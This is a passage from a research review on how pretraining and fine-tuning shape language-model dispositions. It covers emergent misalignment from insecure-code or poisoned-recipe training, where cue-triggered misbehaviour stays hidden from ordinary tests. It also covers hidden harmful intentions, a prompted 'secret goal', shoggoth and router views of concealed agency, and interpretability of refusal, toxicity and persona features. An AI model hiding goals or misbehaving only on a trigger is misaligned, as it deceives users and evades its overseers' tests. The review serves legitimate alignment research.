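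Mixing bad examples with good ones had similar results. In one experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were normal recipes without fish. In another, Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with helpful and harmless conversations. They then compared the models' answers to ordinary questions with their answers to questions that contained a cue. For the recipes, the cue was a reference to the sea. For the code, it was an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

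| Model and bad training data | Without a cue | With a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous recipes | 0% | 8.7% (for a user bored on a fishing trip) |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

A developer who tested the models only on the ordinary questions would have passed all five. Real training data is also a mixture, and a few bad examples in it may share an unusual feature that nobody thinks to test.

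### The persona selection model

Betley and colleagues did not establish how bad behaviour spreads from one task to another, and Nature Asia describes this as still unclear. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain it by proposing that post-training selects and refines one of the many characters that a model learned to simulate in pretraining. The traits of this character, the Assistant, largely determine how the finished product behaves. On their theory, one can predict the effect of training on an answer by asking what sort of character would give that answer to that request, because the Assistant will become more like that character.

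Marks and colleagues do not claim that the basic idea is original. Andreas (2022), janus (2022) and Shanahan and colleagues (2023) had already described language models as simulators of many characters, and nostalgebraist (2025) had discussed the assistant as one of them. The theory is also closely related to the conditioning hypothesis about RLHF, with the added claim that training conditions mainly on a character.

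In its more formal version, the theory treats each training example as evidence. Write c for a possible character, x for a request and y for the answer used in training. Then

P(c | x, y) ∝ P(c) · P(y | x, c)

so a character gains weight if it was likelier than others to give that answer. With invented numbers, let 1% of the weight start on malicious characters and 99% on well-meaning ones. Malicious characters slip insecure code into an ordinary task half the time, and well-meaning ones do so 2% of the time, by accident. One insecure answer then raises the weight on malice from 1% to about 20%, and a second raises it to 86%. But if the user has asked for insecure code, and both kinds of character would supply it 90% of the time, the weight on malice stays at 1% however many examples there are. This is how the theory accounts for the educational control and for inoculation prompting.

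Taken literally, the formula predicts that thousands of insecure answers would make malice nearly certain, yet the tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to only about a fifth of the test questions. Marks and colleagues allow for a lower rate. They say insecure code also fits a sarcastic or subversive character, and it presumably fits an incompetent one too, who might be pleasant about everything else. They also say that training produces a distribution over versions of the Assistant, which the conversation then shifts. That fits the models that misbehaved only near the sea. But nobody knows the starting weights, so the theory can't be used to predict whether the rate should be 2%, 20% or 90%.

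The harmless prompts that triggered misconduct in inoculated models are harder for the theory to explain. An instruction with the opposite meaning to the inoculation prompt should, if anything, suggest a better-behaved character. It seems more likely that the models had linked misconduct to the form of the prompt. A supporter of the theory could reply that this form had become the cue for a bad character, and Dubiński and colleagues do speak of "conditional personas". But the theory would then allow almost any feature of the text to select a character for almost any reason.

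### Explaining results and predicting them

The theory connects some results that otherwise look unrelated. A model trained to use archaic names for birds began to answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, saying, for example, that the United States had 38 states. Someone who uses those names is more likely to have lived then. In another experiment, researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a sentence about not revealing its secret goal, and left the goal for the model to fill in. It wrote that the goal was making paperclips. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal, which is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI. The result is good evidence that the stereotype came from pretraining, but it is no evidence that the model had a secret goal, because the prompt supplied that idea.

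If training on bad conduct in one area makes an assistant behave worse in general, training on good conduct should have the opposite effect. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) tested this by taking models tuned only for helpfulness and training them on two narrow kinds of safety example, about harassment and illegal acts. The models became safer across a broad benchmark, including in categories that the researchers had removed from the training data. The amount of transfer varied significantly with the ethical principles used in training. OpenAI's experiment with beneficial traits is consistent with these results. Both findings could also be explained without a character, because a network could learn a general habit of caution.

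Many of these explanations came after the results. Had the insecure-code models stayed well behaved, a supporter of the theory could have said that most insecure code on the internet comes from careless programmers who mean no harm, so training on it should only make the Assistant careless. Supporters can fairly reply that the flaws in Betley and colleagues' data were unprompted and often served no purpose, which suggests malice more than a typical beginner's mistake does, and that the theory only requires malice to rise from its starting level. But the argument still depends on how strongly pretraining text associates such code with malice, which nobody had measured before the experiment. Researchers could make the theory easier to refute by using a base model to estimate this association before fine-tuning.

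Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, made a prediction of this more demanding kind. If the tuned model's characters come from pretraining, its base model should recognise their traces in text, even where a reader sees nothing. The experiment had four steps:

1. Amram told the tuned version of Olmo 3 7B that it secretly wanted to harm the user but had no opportunity to do so, and should therefore act helpful, harmless and honest.
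2. The model answered everyday dilemmas, such as what to do when a cashier gives too much change. A copy without the secret instruction answered the same questions.
3. Amram filtered out answers that looked harmful or unusual.
4. The base model then scored how probable each remaining answer was under two descriptions, one of an assistant with a secret wish to harm and one of an ordinary assistant.

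When scores were summed over 30 answers, the base model ranked a secretly harmful set above an ordinary set 94% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The tuned model that had written the answers was right only 36% of the time when Amram asked it directly which instructions lay behind them, and GPT-4.1 was right 48% of the time. Qwen2.5, a base model from another family, reached 82% on the same answers, so the traces are not specific to Olmo's weights. Amram suggests that a model told to hide a harmful wish may imitate the writing style of characters in its pretraining data who hide such wishes.

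The 94% result supports the theory, but less specifically than it seems to. A vague description of an assistant with a hidden intention worked just as well as the one that mentioned harm. The vague description also picked out answers from a model told to love owls, which had nothing to hide, so it mostly detected that a model had received some instruction. Specific descriptions did better at telling a secret wish to harm from a secret wish to be the user's friend, succeeding 88% of the time. All the models were small, and Amram gave them their intentions in a prompt. Intentions that come from training may affect answers differently.

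### Results that complicate the theory

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) searched a million web documents for those that most activated the internal features behind emergent misalignment, and found recurring stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on the same content rewritten as instructions and responses did, even in other models. This is compatible with the theory that training selects a character, because a villainous reply to a user is evidence about the Assistant in a way that a story about a villain is not. It counts against the simpler idea that training on descriptions of bad behaviour is enough to cause it.

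The misaligned character that training selects also varies with the dataset. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct on six narrow datasets and then asked the resulting models about themselves. Different datasets produced qualitatively different characters, and the models' descriptions of themselves matched their harmful behaviour in only some cases.

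Costa and Vicente think that harmful training also damages a model's ability to play characters. They asked models to answer a questionnaire about moral values while playing each of 100 people. Before the training, 19% of GPT-4o's ratings were at one end of the scale or the other. The share was 73% for the version trained on insecure code and 48% for the version trained on secure code. The models also became less consistent when repeatedly answering the same question as the same person. The training did not detectably reduce their general knowledge.

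If training only selected a character, it would move the Assistant within an intact set of characters. These results suggest that the set itself becomes cruder, with fewer characters who hold moderate views. Much of the damage was not specific to harmful data. Consistency fell by an average of 75% after fine-tuning on insecure code and by 60% after fine-tuning on secure code. Narrow training of any kind seems to make a model worse at playing characters, and insecure code has a somewhat larger effect.

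### How complete is the theory?

Marks and colleagues are confident that the Assistant's character matters a great deal, but unsure whether it explains everything a model does. The disagreement is about agency, roughly meaning having preferences about the future and acting to satisfy them.

On the operating system view, only the character has agency. The network is like a computer running a simulation and has no goals of its own. Post-training may add simple mechanisms, such as a filter on sexual content, but none that pursue goals. If this is right, making an assistant safe only requires giving the Assistant character good traits.

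On the opposite view, the network itself has goals, possibly quite alien ones, and plays the Assistant only because doing so serves them. Internet users depict this as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, wearing a smiling mask. In a situation unlike anything in training, the network could stop playing the Assistant. Knowing the Assistant's character would then be of little help in predicting the network's behaviour in the cases that matter most.

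The router view falls between these and holds that post-training creates a mechanism that chooses among characters. Marks and colleagues illustrate it with a model that can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train the model to be well informed but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case both characters tell the truth, so a test that looked for signs of a character lying would find nothing, even though the user is misled.

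In other variants, a second character with its own opinions plays the Assistant, as an actor would, or the Assistant's behaviour follows the plot of a story rather than the aims of any character. For example, a model might have learned to continue a plot in which a helpful assistant slowly becomes corrupt. The Assistant would then have no plan to turn bad, and examining its present character would not reveal the danger.

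### The coin-flip test

Marks and colleagues describe an experiment that bears on these views. They wrote a message in which a user offers two tasks and flips a coin to decide between them. Heads means calculating the probability of rolling a total of seven with two dice, one of the tasks Claude Sonnet 4.5 most prefers. Tails means writing a program to poison a city's water supply, one of those it least prefers. The message ends just before the result of the flip. The model continues the text from there, so it is writing the user's words, and nothing the Assistant would say can affect the coin.

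Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and with "tails" 1% of the time. The researchers then paired each of five preferred tasks with each of five disliked tasks and tested every pair with the preferred task as heads and as tails, for 50 versions. The tuned model consistently gave the preferred outcome a substantially higher probability. Its base model typically stayed near 50%, the accurate prediction for a coin flip.

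Since the two models share their pretraining, the bias came from later training. It also affected text outside the Assistant's turns, which rules out the strictest version of the operating system view, that a tuned model is still a pure predictor and has only learned who the Assistant is. Looser versions are still possible, since the Assistant's traits might affect everything the network writes, including the words of other people. The shoggoth view is that the network itself has acquired the preferences, while the story view is that it has learned to predict worlds in which events go the way the Assistant would like.

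Learned avoidance of harmful text may also explain the bias in the water-supply example. Post-training penalises harmful text, and "tails" makes such text likely to follow. A network that had learned to steer away from such openings would show the same bias without preferring anything. The same model always changes the subject when given the start of a document on making anthrax, even though the document contains no user or assistant. Repeating the coin flip with tasks that are disliked but harmless, such as tedious ones, would help to distinguish a general preference from avoidance of harm.

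Other text written outside the chat format looks much more like a base model's. Given a request for a poem about cats, with none of the usual markers of a conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 continued the text as if it were part of a programming file. Marks and colleagues take this as evidence against strong shoggoth views, because a network with its own persistent goals would presumably show some sign of them here. The evidence is modest, since a goal might have no bearing on a file about cats. They conclude that none of these observations is strong evidence for one view over another.

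### Heavier post-training

Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect a model's agency to stay within the characters it simulates. Post-training may teach the model little that is new, and a network that can already simulate people can easily produce the behaviour its trainers want by simulating a suitable person. They expect the first reason to weaken as post-training grows. Reinforcement learning can produce agency without characters, as it has in programs that learned chess and Go from scratch. The second reason could also weaken if developers train models for work unlike anything people do, such as running hundreds of factories directly from sensor data. However, pretraining data now describes earlier AI assistants, which gives new models a character closer to their actual role.

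They had not noticed the theory becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training expanded substantially, but they had not measured this. The grader's growing influence over o3's behaviour could support the theory or count against it, since it might reflect a familiar kind of character or something unlike any character in human text.

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the theory for current models but argues that it will fail for much more capable ones. The essay points out that pretraining text contains no real examples of a superintelligent AI. Reinforcement learning that produces one will have to extend the Assistant's values to questions no human character has faced, by a process very unlike human reflection. The extended values may differ from the ones people would have reached. A commenter replied that nothing need change suddenly at that point, since traits that developers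 have reinforced all along would probably persist, and that the greater danger is a character that was only ever pretending to be good. Both arguments are speculative, and experiments on existing models can't settle them.

### Further training that undoes tuning

The experiments above test how far the effects of a small amount of training can spread. Researchers can also test how much further training it takes to undo the original tuning. Costa and Vicente cite several studies in which small harmful datasets, low-compute updates to a few weights and even harmless fine-tuning weakened a model's safety training. If the assistant's behaviour is so easily lost, perhaps the pretrained model is still there underneath and its behaviour can return.

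*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), by Ji and colleagues, gives a theoretical reason to think so. Ji and colleagues treat training as compression of all the data a model has seen, because text that a model finds probable takes fewer bits to store. They argue that when later training disturbs the model, the compression of each dataset changes in inverse proportion to its size, so the larger pretraining dataset is affected less than the alignment dataset. They use the term "elasticity" for the resulting tendency to keep the pretraining distribution and forget the alignment data.

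Suppose pretraining has 10 trillion tokens and tuning has 10 million. Raising the loss by one bit on every tuning token adds 10 million bits in total, as does raising it by a millionth of a bit on every pretraining token. A system that minimised the total loss would therefore accept a much worse fit to the tuning data in exchange for a very slightly better fit to the pretraining data.

Ji and colleagues report that experiments confirmed the effect, and that it grew stronger with larger models and more pretraining data. If that trend continued, tuning would become more fragile as models improved. They acknowledge that the theory relies on an assumption about how the data is distributed, and that cost kept them from testing elasticity systematically across all of pretraining and alignment.

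The compression argument is also incomplete. Further fine-tuning normally rewards a model only for fitting the new examples, with no reward for continuing to compress its pretraining data. The old data can influence the outcome only through the weights that pretraining produced. Experiments are needed to determine whether those weights behave as though the old objective still applied, because this can't be inferred from the size of the datasets alone.

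A model can also lose its tuned behaviour without returning to that of its base model. After GPT-4o was trained on insecure code, it remained a fluent assistant that sometimes gave malicious answers. It did not start continuing questions with more questions, as a base model might. To demonstrate a return, researchers would have to show that the model had moved towards its own base model's behaviour, and not just towards whatever the new data favoured.

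Behaviour from fine-tuning can also persist through further training. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. The models could pass the standard tests afterwards, but prompts with cues from the code still brought out misalignment. Both stages were small fine-tuning runs, so the size of pretraining can't explain why the effects of the first survived. Good behaviour may persist too, since OpenAI's trait-trained model kept much of its good conduct outside medicine after training on harmful medical advice. How long a disposition survives probably depends on how training instilled it, which situations the later data covers, and how much data each stage used.

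## Comparing base and tuned models on the inside

Behavioural tests can't show whether the pretrained model is still present in a tuned assistant, so some researchers have compared the internals of base and tuned models. They have mostly found that tuning keeps mechanisms from pretraining and changes how strongly, or when, they operate. There are exceptions, particularly for refusal, and the methods probably detect reused mechanisms more easily than new ones.

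Researchers compare the models' weights, activations or features. Weights stay fixed while the model answers, whereas activations are the numbers the network computes from a particular text. A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to something recognisable, such as French text or a request for something illegal. To find features, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large dictionary of patterns and rebuilds each set of activations from a few of them.

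Many features act as directions, so a researcher can strengthen one while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activations, v the direction and α the strength of the change. Changing activations this way is called steering, and it tests whether a feature helps to cause a behaviour. If a feature merely accompanies refusals, adding it should make little difference, but if it helps to cause them, the model should start refusing harmless requests.

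### How far tuning moves the weights

In *What a Weight Update Buys*, Shiromani (2026) measured how far different training stages moved the weights of open models and how much this changed their next-token probabilities. The last column of the table compares the change in probabilities, measured by KL divergence, with the change caused by a random weight update of the same size.

| Training stage | Movement, relative to the size of the weights | Effect, compared with a random change |
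|---|---|---|
| Last part of pretraining and midtraining, Olmo 3 7B | 37–38% | about 1 time |
| SFT, Olmo 3 7B | 15–16% | 5.4–5.7 times |
| Reinforcement learning from the base model, Olmo 3 7B | 0.06–0.15% | 388–1,508 times |
| DPO, OLMo 2 1B | 0.085% | 1,452 times |

For small changes, the KL divergence grows with the square of the distance moved. A random change would therefore have to be about 38 times as large as the OLMo 2 DPO update to have the same effect, so the direction of a change matters as well as its size.

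Part of the contrast between stages comes from how far each one moved the weights, since SFT and DPO usually have less effect per unit of movement as training continues. In small controlled runs where both had moved the weights equally far, DPO's effect was only two to four times that of SFT. The low figure for pretraining describes movement late in the run, which Shiromani attributes largely to random noise in training, so it doesn't mean that pretraining taught the model little.

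Another approach is to count the weights that changed at all. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that 68.5% to 96% of weights stayed the same through reinforcement learning, which they took to include DPO, compared with only 6% to 15% through SFT. The weights that reinforcement learning changed lay in nearly every part of the network, and retraining only those weights worked at least as well as retraining them all.

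The training text seemed to matter more than the algorithm. SFT on a model's own correct answers left about 90% of weights unchanged in one test, while DPO on unfamiliar answers left about 7% unchanged. *RL's Razor* similarly found that a model forgets less when it learns from its own answers.

Later work traced much of this apparent sparsity to rounding. Models usually run on weights stored in a 16-bit format, which loses changes smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's size. A weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008 before the stored number changes. A typical reinforcement learning step moves it by about 0.000003, so this would take about 26 steps in the same direction. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights received a training signal at each step, yet about 99%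 looked unchanged after rounding. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that only 0.54% of weights stayed the same in a run measured at full precision.

Rounding doesn't explain which weights visibly change. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. The runs changed many of the same weights, more than chance would predict. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, chose which weights to train in advance by measuring how sensitive a base model's own answers were to each one. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, training only the most sensitive 0.1% recovered 85% of full reinforcement learning's gain on maths problems.

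Earlier training therefore seems to determine which weights reinforcement learning can use most effectively. But the reward still determines what those weights are used for, so the number of changed weights is weak evidence of how much of the behaviour came from either stage.

### A wrapper over an intact ability

To see what a change in the weights does, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, built small models whose abilities they knew. They trained one to count letters in a string, nearly always the letter a. They then fine-tuned it to count b, using strings in which b appeared exactly once more than a. The model could succeed by counting a as before and adding one, and it apparently did so:

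- It did badly on new strings in which the two counts were unrelated.
- The researchers could still read the number of a's from its activations.
- When they removed 5 to 15 neurons, it went back to counting a.

Jain and colleagues call this kind of thin, local change a wrapper. They also tested the idea on small models that wrote simple stories. In one test, they fine-tuned a model to avoid plot twists until only 12% of its stories had one. After 300 steps of training it to write twists again, 81% did. A model that had seen no twists in pretraining also started at 12%, but reached only 44% after the same number of steps. Fine-tuning had evidently hidden the first model's ability without removing it.

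The wrapper was clearest when fine-tuning changed the weights in small steps. Larger steps sometimes altered the original ability. The models were tiny and the counting task had a shortcut built in, so a commercial model might not learn the same way.

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, told the language model Llama 7B which objects were in seven boxes and asked it what one box contained. They traced the base model's answers to 72 attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another. They tested the same heads in three tuned versions of the model, with all other heads disabled.

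| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of the whole model | Accuracy with only the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | nothing | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna | conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat | arithmetic, using an adapter | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat | arithmetic, changing all weights | 82% | 72% |

The heads also did much the same thing in each model, passing along the position of the right box. When Prakash and colleagues copied these heads' activations from a tuned model into the base model, the base model improved. This shows that tuning had made an existing mechanism work better.

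The original heads recover at least 88% of each tuned model's accuracy, but most of that accuracy was there before tuning. Arithmetic training added 16 percentage points, of which the original heads account for only 6 or 7. The corresponding mechanisms in the arithmetic-tuned models had 175 heads, including most of the original ones, so fine-tuning both strengthened and extended the mechanism.

### Facts, truth and refusal in newer models

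Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base and tuned versions of newer models, mainly with 7 or 8 billion parameters. To find where a model stores facts, they gave it a false statement, such as that Seattle is in France, and replaced some of its activations with those from a true statement about Paris. If the model then classified the false statement as true, the replaced activations must have carried relevant information. Maps of where such activations occurred were almost identical in the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, with correlations of at least 0.98.

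Du and colleagues then moved activations between the two versions. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the tuned model, but transfers in the other direction often failed. Post-training had kept the old representations of facts and added new ones.

Researchers also looked for directions in the models' activations that represent truth and refusal. The truth direction was very similar before and after tuning, and adding the base model's version to the tuned model's activations changed its judgements as intended. The refusal direction differed between the two models. One taken from a tuned model worked in its base model, but one taken from the base model had little effect in the tuned model.

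Post-training seems to have largely preserved the model's internal representation of truth while changing how it produces refusals. This fits the distinction between abilities and dispositions fairly well and is compatible with Chen and colleagues' results on refusal and the output layer.

### How DPO makes a model less toxic

Preference tuning could make a model less toxic by erasing whatever in it produces toxic language, or by making the model use it less. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) investigated this in GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019. They found internal components that made swear words and insults more likely. They confirmed the components' role by subtracting their directions from the model's activations, which made the output less toxic.

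Lee and colleagues then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. Its toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but the toxic components were almost unchanged. Many small changes elsewhere in the model had shifted the activations so that they triggered these components less often. The researchers concluded that DPO had bypassed the source of toxic language without removing it. They also restored the toxic behaviour with a small edit, which helps explain why the earlier behaviour of some tuned models is easy to bring back.

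The bypass was only a small part of the explanation. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) repeated the study on GPT-2 medium and three newer models, the largest of which was Llama 3.1 8B. In each model before DPO, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their values after DPO. This should have reproduced the drop in toxicity if those neurons were responsible for it.

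In Llama 3.1 8B, the change lowered the toxicity score only from 0.496 to 0.488, while DPO lowered it to 0.241. Across the four models, the toxic neurons accounted for about 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. The rest came from small shifts throughout the network. Slightly more than half of the neurons pushed less towards toxic language after DPO, and the others pushed more towards it. When Yang and colleagues copied only the shifts that reduced toxicity, in four large groups of neurons, Llama's score fell to 0.278.

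The weights of individual neurons had again barely changed, so the newer models also kept their means of producing toxic text, but no single mechanism had suppressed it. Yang and colleagues also matched or beat DPO by adjusting activations without any training, which is strong evidence that a distributed shift can produce the improvement.

Other preference data and methods can change a model's internals in quite different ways. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) examined how preference tuning changed the features of models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Tuning greatly increased the share of activity in features related to style and reduced the share in features related to alignment. Causal tests showed that the style features contributed most to meeting the training objective. This may reflect what people reward more than what preference tuning can do. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment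 Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared six preference methods in three model families and found that the internal changes varied with both the method and the model. Findings about toxicity and DPO are therefore a poor guide to preference tuning in general.

### Features for characters

Du and colleagues cite Kissane and colleagues (2024), who found that an autoencoder trained on a base model can also reconstruct the activations of its tuned version. The two models must therefore represent much text in similar ways. An autoencoder can still miss a small but important part of the activations, so the finding is evidence of broad continuity but does not rule out new mechanisms in the tuned model.

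Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used an autoencoder to study why training a model to behave badly in one narrow area can make it behave badly in others. They compared GPT-4o's features before and after such training and found several that became more active. The most influential was a "toxic persona" feature, which was most active in pretraining text on the words of morally questionable characters.

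Steering experiments supported the idea that the feature helps cause misaligned behaviour. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models made them behave better. This is some of the best evidence from inside the models for the theory that training selects a character, because the same feature links fictional villains to an assistant's conduct. But it doesn't show that stories about villains were enough to cause that conduct, and Vetter and colleagues' fine-tuning results suggest that they were not.

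Persona vectors offer a simpler way to find a trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, prompted a model to show a trait, such as sycophancy, and then to avoid it. They averaged the activations over each set of answers and subtracted one average from the other:

v = average of h with the trait − average of h without it

Adding a trait's vector v to the model's activations while it answered brought out the trait, and subtracting v suppressed it. When Chen, Arditi and colleagues fine-tuned models on various datasets, the change in a trait correlated closely with how far the activations moved along its vector. Fine-tuning could therefore change a disposition by moving the model along a direction it already had. But the researchers found the vectors in instruction-tuned models, so their results don't establish whether pretraining or earlier tuning created those directions.

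*The Assistant Axis* (2026) recorded activations while models played many different characters and looked for the main ways the characters differed. The most important direction ran from the default assistant to characters very unlike it. Steering models towards the assistant end made them keep to that role, while steering them away made them more likely to take on other identities.

The same direction exists in base models, where it promotes helpful human types such as consultants and coaches. Pretraining therefore seems to have supplied much of the assistant's character, and post-training made one end of the axis the default. Deliberate prompts and some ordinary conversations can still move a model away from that default.

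In all three studies, steering shows only that adding a direction can change behaviour, often at a strength the model would rarely reach by itself. Subtracting a direction from a tuned model is more informative about tuning, because it tests whether the new behaviour depends on that direction.

### Features that appear only after tuning

Researchers have also tested the case for reuse by looking for features that are new in the tuned model. One method is to train a crosscoder, which is an autoencoder, on both models at once. It has a single dictionary, but each feature has two directions, one for reconstructing the base model's activations and one for the tuned model's. If the base model's direction shrinks to zero, the feature appears to exist only in the tuned model.

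A feature that appears only in the tuned model may represent something already present in the base model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes two ways this can happen. Standard crosscoders are trained with a penalty for each feature they use, and the penalty grows with the feature's strength. Suppose a feature for polite requests is strong in the tuned model and weak in the base model. Describing the weak version may improve the reconstruction too little to offset the penalty, so the crosscoder sets it to zero. In the other case, the base model has the same information, but the crosscoder describes it with a different combination of features. Both errors exaggerate how much tuning added.

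The researchers reduced these errors by limiting how many features the crosscoder could use at once, instead of penalising their strength. Some features were still specific to the tuned model, including several that responded to different reasons for refusing and others related to false information and personal questions. This agrees with Du and colleagues' evidence that tuning changes refusal more than truth. Even these features may be new combinations of features learned in pretraining.

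### Why reuse is easier to find

Marks and colleagues draw on persona features to support their theory that training selects a character, but they concede that such findings may reflect a selection effect. An autoencoder trained on a base model, or on ordinary web text, learns a dictionary of features suited to what the model had before tuning. When applied to a tuned model, it describes the model in terms of those features and can miss any that tuning added.

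People also have to interpret the features. A feature that responds to villains in novels is easy to name because pretraining text contains many examples. A feature that reinforcement learning had created for managing a long programming task might respond to nothing recognisable in that text, and researchers might discard it as noise. Training autoencoders on activations from the tuned model's own work would help include such features in the dictionary, but wouldn't make them easier to name.

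Researchers can avoid part of this problem by measuring how much of a change the old mechanisms leave unexplained, which doesn't require recognising any new ones. The base model's attention heads accounted for less than half of the improvement in box-tracking from arithmetic training, and the toxic neurons accounted for about 3% of DPO's effect in Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers could test persona features in a similar way by cancelling a tuned model's movement along every known persona direction and measuring how much of its new behaviour remained, especially on prompts unlike those used to find the directions.

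## Experiments that change the pretraining data or swap the base model

Comparing a base model with its tuned version shows which mechanisms remain after tuning, but not how the assistant would have behaved after different pretraining. The most direct test is to change the pretraining, repeat the later stages exactly and compare the finished assistants. Any consistent difference between them must come from pretraining.

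Changing the pretraining data is expensive, so few researchers have done it. In the main study of this kind, training one model took about 20,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $35,000, and every change to the data requires training another model. A cheaper alternative is to apply the same fine-tuning to several existing base models, but these usually differ in much more than their training text.

Both kinds of experiment suggest that pretraining affects a finished model's dispositions as well as its abilities, even after SFT and preference training. In some cases the effect is hard to see in the base model and appears only after fine-tuning.

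### Exchanging instruction data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, asked where language models get cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgement first described in people. Someone subject to the framing effect, for example, prefers a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. To test for anchoring, the researchers asked a model how much it would allocate to some purpose, with and without first asking whether it would allocate more than 74%. They rescaled the difference between the two sets of answers to lie between −1 and 1, and used the result as the model's score for that bias. They measured 32 biases this way.

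Itzhak and colleagues used a method they call cross-tuning, in which they tuned two base models on each of two instruction datasets. OLMo 7B had previously been tuned on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations, and T5 11B on Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks. The researchers trained each of the four combinations of model and dataset three times with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples, so that they would not mistake random variation in training for an effect of the data.

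If biases come mainly from the base model, the OLMo models should resemble each other whichever data they learned from. If biases come mainly from the instruction data, the models tuned on Tulu-2 should resemble each other instead. To compare the two groupings, the researchers treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space. For each model, let a be its average distance from the others in its group and b its average distance from those in the other group. Its silhouette score is

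s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The average score is close to 1 when the groups are compact and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap. Grouping by base model gave 0.104, by instruction data 0.028, and at random 0.014. When the researchers shuffled the labels 100 times, the base-model score was significantly better than chance, but the instruction-data score was not.

Both scores are low, however. Two models with the same base were 1.18 units apart on average, only about 11% closer than two with different bases, which were 1.33 apart. The base model mattered more than the instruction data, but neither came close to determining the whole pattern. OLMo and T5 also have different architectures and sizes, which may account for some of the difference.

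Itzhak and colleagues found the same grouping in versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other people had tuned, so the result is less likely to depend on the small adapters used in the main experiment, which might have limited how much tuning could change a model. The evidence still covers only four base models, and the experiment compared instruction datasets rather than preference data or RLHF.

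Belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, suggests how pretraining might exert its influence. On a test with valid arguments, neither base model showed much bias, with OLMo scoring 0.04 and T5 scoring −0.03. After the original tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. Most of the cross-tuned models shifted in the same direction as other models with the same base, even when they were tuned on the other model's data. The base model seems to have influenced how the model responded to tuning, which could not have been predicted from its scores before tuning.

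### Reward models with different bases

Preference training can depend on the base model through the reward model, which developers usually build from an existing language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether the reward model retains the values of the language model it was built from.

Researchers asked reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. Earlier work had found that one reward model built on Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while one built on Llama scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences. Across ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question, those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher than those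 built on Gemma did, and words about relationships lower.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings. The gap between them was widest at the start. On a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, it narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. In other runs, mitigating the gap took about 100,000 comparisons or more, and even that did not close the gap between reward models built on Qwen and those built on Llama or Gemma.

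These reward models started from instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma, so the experiment alone can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of earlier tuning. But the purely pretrained versions already showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave to those words. The main weakness is that the test covers only one-word answers, so it doesn't show whether a reward model that favours "Freedom" would also favour different advice about, say, leaving a job to care for a parent.

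The result still complicates the formula for ideal RLHF. If the reward model keeps preferences from its own base model, pretraining influences the reward as well as the starting probabilities. Suppose that raters are indifferent between two answers, but the reward model scores one of them 0.5 higher because of an inherited preference. At β = 0.5, ideal RLHF would multiply the ratio of that answer's probability to the other's by e¹ ≈ 2.7.

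### Marking good and bad text

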